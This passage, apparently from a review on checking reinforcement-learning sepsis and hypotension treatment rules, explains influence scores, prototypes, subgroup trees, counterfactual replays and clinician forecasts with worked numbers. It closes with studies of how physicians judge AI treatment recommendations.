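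Working backward through all the rounds could include that effect. Ilyas and Engstrom's calculation covers any training process made of small, smooth steps, and it can also track the network that supplies the targets. Their method suits a value estimate because the estimate is a single number. They report that scoring every record for one result takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model once. At that rate, scoring all 6,863 low-blood-pressure transitions would take about as much computation as three to five training runs, instead of 6,863. Pei and colleagues train three networks for each policy, so comparing two policies would require the calculation for six networks.

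Individual influence takes more computation than total influence because each patient's starting value is a separate result. For 346 starting points, the calculation would take the equivalent of more than 1,000 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce this computation by measuring a few combinations of results and approximately reconstructing the separate influences from them. Total influence needs no reconstruction because an average over starting points is already one such combination.

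Nobody appears to have tested this approach on fitted Q-evaluation for medical records, and three difficulties are likely. The first is that what Ilyas and Engstrom call the exact influence function gives an exact rate of change, not the exact effect of removing data. For transition 4, extrapolating from the rate of change predicts a drop of 0.25, half the true drop of 0.5. The error shrinks when there are many records. With ten outcomes in the improved state instead of two, the predicted drop is 0.050 and the true drop is 0.056.

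Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in a record's weight has a steady, predictable effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred preliminary training steps can fix this, but the scores then omit the influence of records during those steps. If analysts change the training procedure to make it smooth, they should also report the value estimate from the changed procedure, because the scores apply to that estimate.

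Random variation is the remaining difficulty. If repeating the evaluation with different random settings changes the estimate by a standard deviation of 4%, one run with a record and one without it could not reliably detect an influence of 5%. Ten runs of each would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 1.8%, which is probably enough. Analysts should measure this variation before they look for influential records. If the variation is larger than the claimed benefit of the treatment rule, the estimate is already too unstable to support the claim.

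As with the neighbour-based formula, analysts could use the fast scores to make a shortlist, then leave out one shortlisted record at a time and repeat the full evaluation several times to average out the random variation. They could also keep all but the last layer of the network fixed and apply the exact formula for linear fitted Q-evaluation to that layer. This would take little computation and include a record's effect through the targets, but not its effect on the earlier layers.

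### Influence on an estimate and influence on a treatment rule

So far we have held the treatment rule fixed and measured how much its estimated value depends on each record. Many methods for reinforcement learning instead measure how a record changes the policy itself. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates these questions by what the analyst changes, what happens to later data, and what the analyst measures. Rege classes the method of Gottesman and colleagues as a study of an estimator's sensitivity, not of influence on a learned system.

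Removing one training patient can change a rule's estimated value much more than removing one evaluation patient. Suppose developers choose between giving a drug and withholding it by comparing survival in their training data. Of the patients who received the drug, 9 of 10 survived (90%). Of those who did not, 89 of 100 survived (89%), so the rule recommends the drug. In separate evaluation data, 40 of 50 similar patients survived with the drug and 45 of 50 survived without it. The rule's estimated value is therefore 80%, and removing any one evaluation patient changes it by less than 2 percentage points. But removing one training patient who survived on the drug lowers the drug's training survival rate to 8 of 9 (88.9%). The rule then recommends withholding the drug, and its estimated value rises to 90%.

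Now suppose the developers remove one training patient who survived on the drug. Survival with the drug falls to 8 of 9, or 88.9%, so the rule changes and recommends withholding the drug. The new rule's estimated value is 90%. The estimate for the original rule was stable, but the choice of rule depended on a single patient. A clinician who reviewed only the evaluation data would not discover that dependence.

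The example also shows why gradient methods have trouble with learned rules. Slightly reducing that patient's weight in the training data doesn't change the recommendation, so the rate of change is zero, but removing the patient entirely reverses it. A rule that assigns probabilities to treatments can change more gradually, which makes it easier to analyse with gradients.

The table places several methods in Rege's scheme.

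| Method | What the analyst changes | Later data | What the analyst measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues | One transition or trajectory | Fixed | Estimated value of a fixed policy |
| *GUILD* (2026) | The weight of one demonstration trajectory | Fixed | Performance of the learned policy |
| *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) | One record from the latest round | Not followed beyond the round | Behaviour or return of the current policy |
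| *RL-IF* | One use of a record in training | Change with the policy | Approximate return of the final policy |

*GUILD* uses the technique closest to what a neural treatment evaluation would need. It applies the method of Ilyas and Engstrom to measure how each trajectory affects a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. Its scores help developers improve a policy, but a clinician reviewing a claim needs to know whether the policy's estimated value is reliable.

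When a system collects its own data as it learns, changing one experience can also change the data it collects later. Rege proves that one cannot, in general, determine the full effect of such a change from records of what actually happened. In one of his examples, an experience looks helpful if the later data stay fixed and harmful if they can change, or the reverse.

*RL-IF* found that allowing for changes in later data made little practical difference in its two robot tests. The correlations with retraining were 0.192 and 0.218 with this allowance, and 0.191 and 0.218 without it. The tests covered only two consecutive rounds of training, and *RL-IF* notes that the effect could be larger elsewhere.

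Its results also show that judging a record too soon can be misleading. In a simulated moon landing, some experiences that looked harmful in the training round that used them improved the final policy. Across six tasks, removing the experiences with the worst long-term scores let agents reach the same performance with an average of 42.8% fewer simulated runs. The researchers could confirm the improvement by running the new policies in the simulators.

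An early patient record could also affect later data if a hospital adopted a treatment rule and then retrained it on patients it had helped treat. An error in that record could change which treatments those patients received, and therefore the data used to train the next version. Removing the record from the final dataset would not undo that effect.

### Medical uses of attribution

Medical tests of these methods have mostly involved diagnosis and prediction, where researchers can check the model against known answers. Koh and Liang used influence functions to find the cause of a fault they had created in a model that predicted hospital readmission. They started with records of about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals. The data included 24 children under 10, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that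 three of the remaining four had been. The model trained on the remaining records misclassified many children in the test data.

The influence scores made the cause obvious, but the model's coefficients did not, since 14 of its 127 inputs had larger coefficients than the one identifying children. For one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. A clinician reviewing a value estimate would hope to see something like this, because finding those four records helps identify a whole group that the data represented badly. All four records were accurate, so correcting or deleting them would not have solved the problem. The model was also a logistic regression, for which influence functions work well.

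Ghorbani and Zou applied Data Shapley to UK Biobank, a large British health database. Using data from 1,000 patients for each disease, they predicted future breast cancer with 68.7% accuracy and skin cancer with 56.4%. Removing patients with low values improved the predictions, and removing those with high values made them worse. Recruiting new patients similar to the high-value ones from a pool of 2,000 improved the predictions more than recruiting at random.

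Ghorbani and Zou also valued the data from whole medical centres. In a dataset of 3,180 people for predicting colon cancer, one of 22 centres, Nottingham, had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the ages of people with and without a later diagnosis did not differ significantly. They suggest that this explains the negative value. The evidence is weak, because the centres averaged only about 145 people each, and a real difference in age could easily go undetected in a group that small. Even if the explanation is right, Nottingham's patients may differ from the others without their records containing errors, and a model trained without them could work less well in Nottingham.

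Their test with skin images comes closest to finding bad medical data. They collected 1,155 images of seven kinds of skin lesion from an internet search, expecting some to be mislabelled, irrelevant or of poor quality. They scored each image by how much it helped a model classify 400 images that experts had taken and labelled. After they deleted the images with negative scores and gave more weight to the most useful ones, accuracy on another 400 expert images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time, and the improved model was still far too inaccurate for clinical use. The researchers did not report how many of the deleted images were mislabelled, and some may have been correctly labelled but unlike the experts' photographs.

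The improvement depended on trustworthy answers from experts. Developers of a new treatment rule have no equivalent, because they don't know patients' outcomes under the rule unless they run a trial.

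## Showing patient types, imagined outcomes or expert forecasts instead

A list of influential records shows a clinician which patients an estimate depends on, but not which kinds of patient are missing or how a patient who died might have fared under the new treatment rule. Other displays address these gaps by summarizing the records as a few typical patients or subgroups, or by simulating a real patient's stay under the rule. Clinicians can also add evidence by forecasting the outcomes of treatments that nobody gave. Developers can avoid part of the problem by proposing only rules that stay close to what the records contain.

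### A few typical patients

Importance sampling needs an estimate of how likely clinicians were to give each treatment. Matsson and Johansson (2022), in *Case-based off-policy evaluation using prototype learning*, obtain it by comparing each patient with a few real past patients, called prototypes. A learning algorithm picks the prototypes, and each one is a patient's history up to some point in the stay. A neural network $e$ turns every history into a list of numbers. The similarity between a history $h$ and prototype $j$, whose history is $h_j$, is

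$$s_j(h)=\exp\big(-\lVert e(h)-e(h_j)\rVert^2\big)$$

This is 1 when the two lists are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The estimated probability of treatment $a$ is then proportional to

$$\exp\Big(c_a+\sum_j B_{aj}\,s_j(h)\Big)$$

If $B_{aj}$ is positive, resembling prototype $j$ makes treatment $a$ more likely. The constant $c_a$ is the baseline for treatment $a$. Matsson and Johansson mostly used ten prototypes and let only the two most similar ones affect each prediction, so a clinician can read two charts to see why the model predicted a certain treatment.

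The analyst also uses the prototypes to divide up the value estimate, assigning each patient to them in proportion to similarity and then calculating how much of the estimate comes from each type. In the earlier five-patient example, suppose patients A, B and C resemble one prototype (type X) on admission, and D and E resemble another (type Y).

| | Type X (A, B, C) | Type Y (D, E) |
|---|---|---|
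| Share of patients | 60% | 40% |
| Share of total weight | 20% | 80% |
| Survival under current practice | 33% | 50% |
| Weighted survival under the rule | 25% | 75% |

The 65% survival estimate gives 80% of the weight to type Y, whose survival rate is 75%, and 20% to the other type, whose rate is 25%. But type Y should get only 40% of the weight, its real share of patients, because a treatment rule cannot change who arrives at the hospital. With that correction, estimated survival falls to 45%, compared with 40% under current practice. Five patients are far too few to trust either figure, but splitting them by type shows that most of the apparent gain came from the weights changing the mix of patients.

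#### What the prototypes showed about the AI Clinician

The 2021 version of the paper, *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, describes a test on a replication of the AI Clinician's sepsis rule. The rule appeared better than clinicians' practice under weighted importance sampling, and never giving any fluid or vasopressor appeared better still. All the models of clinicians' behaviour except a logistic regression gave similar results, including the prototype models. The prototypes helped explain the estimates but did not correct them.

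Prototype 3 was a patient, probably severely ill, whom clinicians had treated aggressively. Clinicians rarely leave such patients untreated, so the estimate for a rule that never treats anyone omits most of their deaths, as in the earlier example of the harmful rule. Here a clinician could recognize the problem from a single chart.

Prototype 7 represented relatively healthy patients who usually received nothing, but the AI Clinician recommended fluid for them. The few who received fluid therefore had large weights. For prototypes 6 and 9, the AI Clinician recommended a moderate dose of fluid with a low dose of vasopressor, which clinicians never gave to these patients. The records contain no evidence about that choice, so the estimate does not reflect it.

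Matsson and Johansson then split the estimated value by prototype. At the first step, nearly all patients resembled prototypes 1, 7 or 9, and the AI Clinician looked better than clinicians for prototype 9. Two steps later, eight hours into the data, it looked worse than clinicians for prototype 9 and slightly better for prototype 6, but prototype 6 is one of the types for which the recommended treatment was missing.

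Matsson's *Prototype-Based Off-Policy Evaluation* reports an easier comparison, in which treatment follows the AI Clinician only at the first step and usual practice after that. Each weight then has one factor instead of one for every step, so the estimate varies less. No type of patient benefited greatly. This result does not show whether following the AI Clinician for the whole stay would help, but it also does not support the idea that the AI Clinician's advantage begins with better treatment at the onset of sepsis.

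#### The cost of using so few patients

A model restricted to ten prototypes predicts clinicians' treatment choices less accurately than an unrestricted one. On the sepsis test data, the prototype model that used patients' full histories was correct 57% of the time, compared with 62% for an ordinary network of the same kind. Using 50 or 100 prototypes made only a small difference.

These errors multiply over a stay. Matsson and Johansson measured the effect in a sepsis simulator, where they knew the true probabilities. On a scale where death counts as −1 and survival as +1, the value estimate for stays of about 15 steps was wrong by an average of 0.40 with an ordinary network and 0.46 with ten prototypes. The prototypes therefore added some bias, but much less than the error already present with the ordinary network.

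A more important weakness is that clinicians cannot find an error in one patient's chart by reading a typical patient's chart. If a mistyped dose gives one patient most of the weight in the estimate, that patient's record will probably not be a prototype. The network also learns similarity from treatment choices, so two patients may share a prototype because clinicians treated them alike, even if their chances of survival were very different.

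### Subgroups that the rule helps or harms

A rule can be better on average and still harm some patients. *Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* describes a way to look for them. It uses a decision tree, which splits patients repeatedly by their condition on admission, for example by age and then by blood pressure. In a group $G$ of $n$ patients, the estimated effect of adopting the rule is the average difference between the weighted and actual returns:

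$$\hat\Delta_G=\frac1n\sum_{i\in G}(w_i-1)\,g_i$$

An ordinary tree tends to split too often, because small groups produce extreme estimates by chance. To prevent this, the researchers replaced the measured variance with an upper limit that depends on the effective sample size:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\Delta_G)\le g_{\max}^2\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}}}-\frac1n\right)$$

Here $g_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return. If a group has 100 patients, an effective sample size of 20 and returns between −1 and 1, the limit is 0.04, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.2. A clinician also chooses the smallest effect that would matter, such as 10 percentage points of survival, and the tree favours groups whose effect probably exceeds it.

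The researchers tested the method in a sepsis simulator, using a rule that improved the average result but harmed patients with diabetes and a fast heart rate. The method identified that group. In simulated stays of 13 steps, it produced four groups on average, compared with 26 without the two changes, but its estimates still became poor as stays grew longer.

They then applied it to 14,971 real sepsis patients. One rule looked better than current practice overall, but it appeared to help only three of the five groups, and the other two showed no benefit or possible harm. In a second test, the rule recommended vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them. It appeared to harm the sicker groups, which an intensivist said was what they would expect.

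That agreement is weak evidence, because hidden confounding, like the unrecorded mottled skin in the earlier example, could produce the same pattern. The intensivist's expectation could be right and the estimate still wrong. The method also uses importance weights both to choose the groups and to estimate their effects, so a few heavily weighted patients can distort both steps. The researchers used separate patients for each step, which prevents the same chance result from counting in both, but each step is still noisy.

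A hospital might want to adopt a rule only for the groups with the largest estimated benefit. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) warns that ranking groups this way can lead to unstable decisions, because the benefit in the top group may be very uncertain.

### Replaying a patient's stay under the new rule

When a patient has died, a clinician may ask whether the new rule would have saved them. To help answer this, Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, simulate a counterfactual trajectory for each recorded patient, which is a course the patient might have followed under different treatment. The analyst compares this trajectory with what happened and shows a clinician the patients for whom the two differ most.

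The simulation starts with a model, learned from the records, of how likely each next state is after each treatment. It then needs a way to carry over what is known about this particular patient. Oberst and Sontag assume that chance enters through one random number $G_j$ for each possible next state $j$, drawn from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The patient moves to the state with the highest total:

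$$\text{next state}=\arg\max_j\,\big(\log p_j+G_j\big)$$

This procedure selects state $j$ with probability $p_j$, the probability of that state under the treatment the patient received. To replay a step, the analyst draws random numbers consistent with what happened to the patient, replaces each $p_j$ with the state's probability under the treatment the rule chooses, and selects the state with the new highest total. The simulated course matches the recorded one until the rule and the clinician choose different treatments.

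#### Why data cannot confirm the assumption

Suppose that 50% of similar patients survive with fluid and 60% with a vasopressor. Under the Gumbel-max assumption, every patient who would survive with fluid would also survive with the vasopressor. Of every 100 patients, the ten additional survivors must therefore come from the 50 who would die with fluid. So a patient who received fluid and died would have had a 20% chance of surviving with the vasopressor.

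But the same survival rates would also arise if the vasopressor saved all 50 patients who die with fluid and killed 40 of the 50 who survive with fluid. Survival with the vasopressor would again be 60%, but the patient who died with fluid would certainly have lived on it. Even a perfect randomized trial could not distinguish these possibilities, because nobody can observe the same patient under both treatments. The data alone are consistent with any probability from 20% to 100% that the patient would have lived.

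Oberst and Sontag justify their choice by a condition called counterfactual stability. If a patient reached state $i$, a different treatment could have led to state $j$ instead only if it raises the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than the probability of $i$. This rules out the second possibility, in which a treatment that makes survival more likely kills people who would otherwise have lived. The assumption is reasonable for many treatments, but it may fail for a drug that helps some patients and has fatal side effects in others.

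The condition determines the answer when there are two outcomes, but with three or more, many models satisfy it and give different answers. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, show that the Gumbel-max model can also give odd results. In one of their examples, a step can lead to state 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the observed step led to state 1. They ask what would have happened from a different starting point that leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. The Gumbel-max model raises the probability of state 2 from 0.6 to 0.65. They argue that state 2 should not become more likely after a step in which it was possible but did not occur.

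The choice of model changes which patients appear on the clinician's list. Under any of these models, however, the simulated returns across all patients average to the value that the learned transition probabilities imply. In the example of fluid and vasopressor, the gain is 10 percentage points under both models, but a fifth of the patients who died would have lived under one model and all of them under the other.

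#### A dangerous rule that looked good

Oberst and Sontag tested the display on a simulated sepsis ward with 1,000 patients. The simulated clinicians made nearly optimal decisions using four vital signs and each patient's diabetes status. The researchers then hid glucose and diabetes status from the data and learned a treatment rule from the rest. The rule appeared to outperform the clinicians under both weighted importance sampling and simulation with the learned model, but it did much worse than them when the researchers ran it in the original simulator.

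The counterfactual trajectories gave an equally optimistic average, but they also showed where the optimism came from. The researchers sorted patients by their actual and simulated outcomes. For about 10% of patients, the record ended in death but the simulated stay usually ended in discharge. For one patient, the rule stopped all treatment while glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge.

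The simulator discharges patients only when all four vital signs are normal and treatment has stopped. Because glucose problems were fairly rare, the model had learned that stopping treatment usually led to discharge once the other three signs were normal. A clinician with the full chart could see the glucose readings and notice the mistake.

A reader of individual charts can find this kind of hidden confounding because the fact missing from the model was in the chart. If nobody had measured glucose, the simulated discharge would have looked believable. The researchers had also planted the flaw themselves and knew what to look for. Ji, Oberst and colleagues' later review of the rebuilt AI Clinician is better evidence that comparing simulated courses with charts works on real patients.

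#### Giving a range instead of one simulated course

Lally and colleagues replace the single causal model with limits that cover all the models compatible with the transition probabilities, usually after excluding those that violate stability or behave like their odd example. A clinician would then see a range for the patient's chance of recovery. If the patient's simulated survival depends on the choice of model, the range would be wide, and the clinician would have a reason not to treat the case as evidence for the rule.

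They also used the limits to find treatment changes that would have helped a recorded patient even under the least favourable model. In the sepsis simulator, the worst-case value of these choices averaged 1,660 points, compared with −85 for choices based on the Gumbel-max model. This comparison favours their method, which selects treatments by worst-case value. For one patient whose recorded stay ended badly, the Gumbel-max choices did better on average.

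Those limits assume that the analyst knows the transition probabilities exactly. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes Under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, widen them to account for error in estimating the probabilities from data. In a simple navigation task, the lower limit on a policy's value was 249 with known probabilities, 228 with estimates from 100,000 recorded paths and 183 with estimates from 10,000. The low-blood-pressure evaluation had only 346 patients and a far more complicated state, so limits that account for this error might be too wide to be useful there. Both the original and the widened limits also assume no hidden confounding.

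### Asking clinicians to forecast the missing outcomes

When the records don't contain the treatment that a rule recommends, a clinician may still have an opinion about what that treatment would have done. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) adds such forecasts to the estimate.

Adding each forecast as an extra patient can give the wrong answer, even if the forecast is perfect. Suppose two patients received fluid. One is mildly ill and would survive with any treatment, and the other is severely ill and would die with any treatment. A clinician correctly forecasts that the mildly ill patient would also have survived with a vasopressor. If the analyst adds this forecast as a third patient, the data contain two mildly ill patients and one severely ill one, so estimated survival rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

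Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing each patient's single unit of weight between the real outcome and the forecasts. If clinicians have forecast every alternative treatment and the weight is divided equally, the estimate for one patient and one decision becomes

$$\hat v=\pi_e(a\mid s)\,r+\sum_{\tilde a\ne a}\pi_e(\tilde a\mid s)\,f_{\tilde a}$$

Here $r$ is the real outcome of treatment $a$, and $f_{\tilde a}$ is the forecast for alternative treatment $\tilde a$. Suppose a patient received fluid and died, and a clinician forecasts a 70% chance of survival with a vasopressor. If the rule gives fluid with probability 0.2 and the vasopressor with probability 0.8, the patient contributes 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

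If the rule always gives the vasopressor, the patient contributes 0.7 to the estimate and the real outcome has no effect. In a longer stay, the forecast likewise replaces everything that happened from the first decision where the clinician departed from the rule. The estimate for a rule that often differs from clinicians' decisions is therefore mostly an average of expert forecasts.

#### How much work the forecasts take

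Forecasting every alternative at every step would be impractical. The low-blood-pressure data have 6,863 transitions and 16 possible treatments, so clinicians would have to forecast 15 alternatives at each transition, or 102,945 in total. But if a rule names one treatment in each state, only the forecast at the first step where a patient's treatment differs from the rule affects the estimate, so 346 forecasts would be enough. Clinicians would need to make new forecasts for each new rule.

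These forecasts are also difficult to make, because a clinician has to predict the rest of the patient's stay assuming that every later decision follows the rule. Most clinicians would find it easier to imagine the unusual treatment followed by normal care, so Tang and Wiens also tested forecasts of that kind, with a correction based on a model learned from the records. They used a sepsis simulator with 1,000 patients in each dataset and computed the forecasts instead of asking clinicians.

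| Forecasts used | Typical error | Effective sample size | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 77 | 0.60 |
| Perfect, added as extra patients | 0.128 | 207 | 0.09 |
| Perfect, weighted correctly | 0.013 | 994 | 0.995 |
| Assuming normal care later | 0.070 | 994 | 0.96 |
| Assuming normal care later, then corrected | 0.028 | 994 | 0.98 |

The last three rows all have an effective sample size of 994, although the error in one is more than five times the error in another. Equal sharing makes the weights nearly even whatever the forecasts are, so an analyst who adds forecasts can no longer rely on a low effective sample size to show that the records contain little evidence about a rule.

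#### What happens when the forecasts are wrong

If the forecasts for treatment $a$ are too high by $\epsilon(s,a)$ on average, equal weighting gives the estimate for a single decision a bias of

$$\sum_a\pi_e(a\mid s)\,\big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)\,\epsilon(s,a)$$

averaged over patients. Suppose that clinicians give a vasopressor to 20% of similar patients, the rule gives it to all of them, and true survival with it is 60%. Clinicians forecast 80%. The real outcomes cover 20 of every 100 patients and the forecasts cover the other 80, so estimated survival is 76%. Collecting more patients or more forecasts would not reduce this error. The bias is also largest for rare treatments, where clinicians have the least experience to base a forecast on.

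*CANDOR* combines forecasts with a doubly robust estimator, also for a single decision. It compares three versions. The most reliable uses the forecasts only to train the model $\hat r^{+}$ that predicts outcomes, then corrects its predictions with real outcomes alone:

$$\hat v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat r^{+}(s_i,\pi_e)+\frac{\pi_e(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i\mid s_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r^{+}(s_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

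In the same example, suppose the model has learned the forecast of 80%. The 20 patients who actually received the vasopressor each have a weight of 5, and their outcomes are on average 20 points worse than predicted. The correction is 20 × 5 × (−20) / 100 = −20 points, which brings the estimate back to 60%. The other two versions also use forecasts in the correction, so part of the forecasting error remains.

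This protection depends on having real patients who received the treatment. If none of the 100 patients had received a vasopressor, there would be no real outcomes to correct the forecast, and the estimate would stay at 80%. The safe version therefore works only where the records include patients who were treated as the rule recommends, but forecasts are most needed where there are no such patients. This version also requires the true probabilities of clinicians' choices, which researchers have to estimate from medical records.

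Before relying on clinicians' forecasts, analysts could test them on treatments that patients did receive. Clinicians would forecast the results without seeing them, and analysts would compare the forecasts with what happened. This would show whether a group of clinicians tends to be optimistic, although they might be accurate about familiar treatments and wrong about rare ones.

### Proposing only rules that the records can test

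All the displays so far are used to interpret an estimate after someone has chosen the rule. Zhang and colleagues instead designed their rules for treating low blood pressure so that the records would contain enough evidence to evaluate them. From 102,844 time points, they identified 19 situations, which they call decision regions, where similar patients had received different treatments. In each region, clinicians had used at least two of four options (nothing, fluid, a vasopressor or both) for more than ten patients. The rules specify a treatment only in these regions and follow usual practice everywhere else.

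The three rules, each trained with a different reward, had effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Earlier attempts with the same database had a few hundred or fewer. Because there were only 19 regions, clinicians could also examine every recommendation.

Zhang and colleagues describe several recommendations worth examining more closely. In region 2, patients had borderline low blood pressure but otherwise fairly normal measurements. Clinicians tended to give a vasopressor, while two of the rules recommended no treatment, which seemed reasonable. In regions 6 and 7, the rules recommended both fluid and a vasopressor for patients who had already received high doses. The patients in region 6 also needed a lot of oxygen, and clinicians might have held back fluid to keep it out of the lungs.

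Regions 17 and 18 contained the patients with the lowest pressure, and two of the rules recommended no treatment for them. Outcomes were poor whatever clinicians did, so the model had learned that treatment made little difference. But some untreated patients may have been dying after a decision to stop care, like the untreated patient in the earlier hospital example. A large effective sample size does not rule this out. Similar patients may have received different treatments because clinicians' habits differed, which is useful evidence, or because the patients differed in a way that nobody recorded.

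#### Following the most common treatments

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) describes a simpler way to build treatment rules from current practice. A decision tree predicts which treatment clinicians choose. Each final branch groups patients whom clinicians treat similarly, and the rule allows only the $k$ most common treatments in that group, in their usual proportions.

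Suppose that in every branch, clinicians give fluid to 50% of patients, a vasopressor to 30% and nothing to 20%. With $k=1$, the rule always gives fluid. With $k=2$, it gives fluid to 62.5% and a vasopressor to 37.5%. With $k=3$, it matches current practice. The table shows how many patients would still count toward the estimate after ten decisions.

| Treatments allowed | Agreement at each decision | Patients who agree at all ten |
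|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 80% | 11% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% |

Even a rule that always follows the most common treatment can be impossible to evaluate over a long stay. Allowing a second treatment leaves about a hundred times as many patients to evaluate it on, but the rule then gives less guidance because the clinician has to choose between two options.

The method works better when treatment rarely changes. Matsson and colleagues applied it to 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, who often stay on the same drug from one visit to the next. They used one tree to predict whether a patient switches drugs and another to predict the new drug. They also applied the method to sepsis. In both diseases, their rules had a higher estimated value than current practice on average, while the estimates for rules from reinforcement learning varied too much to be useful. They do not guarantee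 that a rule built this way is better than current practice.

One variant of the rule selects the treatment with the best average outcome among the $k$ most common. This variant can improve more on clinicians' usual choices, but if they give a drug mainly to patients who look sicker, it will tend not to select that drug. A clinician can check for this by reading the few measurements that define the branch and naming what else would affect the decision.

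### What each approach needs from the clinician

The approaches give clinicians different work to do, and each can reveal errors that the others would miss.

| Approach | The clinician's task | Error it can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential records | Judge whether a recorded course is plausible | A mistake in one record that strongly affects the estimate | A mistake repeated across many records |
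| Prototypes | Compare the rule's treatment with usual care for a typical patient | A recommendation with no evidence behind it for that type of patient | A mistake in one unusual record |
| Subgroups | Judge whether the predicted benefit or harm makes sense | Harm to some patients hidden by a good average | Confounding that produces the expected pattern |
| Simulated stays | Compare the simulated course with the full chart | An important fact that the chart contains and the model lacks | An important fact that nobody recorded |
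| Forecasts | Predict the outcome of a treatment not given | A model's prediction that clinicians find implausible | Optimism that clinicians share |
| Restricted rules | Review each recommendation in a few situations | Advice that makes no clinical sense | Unrecorded reasons for different treatments |

Unlike the other approaches, forecasting makes the clinician's answers part of the estimate, so a mistaken judgement changes the number directly. In the other approaches, a clinician who misjudges a case may accept a bad estimate or reject a good one, but the estimate changes only if analysts decide to change the data or the rule. The clinicians who make the forecasts may also review the result, so having different clinicians do the two jobs would be a simple precaution.

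It makes sense to review prototypes first, because they can show in a few minutes that clinicians never gave the recommended treatment to a whole type of patient. Checking influential records is then of little use, since correcting them would not supply the missing evidence. If clinicians did give such patients the treatment, influential records and simulated stays are worth the extra time, and the full charts should be available for both. A vendor's restricted rule may need less of this review, but a hospital still has to ask why clinicians treated similar patients differently.

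Clinicians have had only a small part in testing these approaches. An intensivist commented on the subgroups, and clinicians helped refine the low-blood-pressure rules. But the charts that exposed the glucose error and the forecasts that Tang and Wiens used came from simulators. The simulator tests show what a clinician could find with the right information and accurate judgement, but they don't measure how often real clinicians would find it.

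## How well clinicians judge from what they are shown

Showing clinicians the evidence behind a claim is only worthwhile if it helps them judge the claim better. Most experiments on this question ask clinicians whether to follow one recommendation for one patient. But to judge a value estimate, clinicians have to decide whether a treatment rule would improve outcomes on average, which is harder to learn from individual cases.

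### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians learned from evidence that an AI was wrong. They recruited the physicians through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After excluding those who failed attention checks, they analysed the answers of 223 physicians across two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

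The labels were wrong, because both groups responded identically. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment and label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
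|---|---|---|---|
| 1, highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1, less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2, highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2, less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and thought the drug worked better in them. After the first experiment, they rated the AI's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average. Vinas and colleagues did not ask about reliability in the second experiment.

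The physicians' treatment choices made the labels in the first experiment look correct. At the treatment rates in the table, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, because more of them received an effective drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. On average, each physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug.

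That does not explain the second experiment, in which physicians left most of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and could have seen that these patients recovered just as often. Physicians who gave the useless drug more often also tended to rate it more highly. They may have counted recoveries after treatment without subtracting those that would have happened anyway. A clinician reading the records of patients who did well under a new rule could make the same mistake.

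An earlier version of the experiment, with members of the public, had similar results without describing the labels as coming from an AI, so the problem may be trust in labels generally. The task was artificial, since the physicians had no medical history and were not told whether the AI had been validated. But they had to learn about a treatment's average effect from one patient after another, as a reviewer of influential records might. Analysts can make this easier by giving reviewers both the individual records and a table of outcomes with and without the treatment.

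### Sepsis recommendations with explanations

The 2023 study *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* used a real treatment model, the AI Clinician, which the researchers rebuilt from the records of 18,143 patients. They asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while making decisions about four real patients. They chose cases where the model's recommendation differed from what clinicians usually did.

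Each clinician decided the first case without the AI and the second with a written recommendation. For the third, a chart showed which measurements had determined the patient's state in the model. For the fourth, another chart ranked five possible treatments by their estimated value and showed how often clinicians had chosen each for similar patients.

The researchers identified four patterns of response:

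- Seven clinicians ignored the AI in every decision.
- Twelve negotiated with it, for example by accepting the vasopressor but not the fluid, or by delaying part of the treatment.
- Three either followed a recommendation completely or overrode it, depending largely on how sure they were.
- Two accepted at least part of every recommendation.

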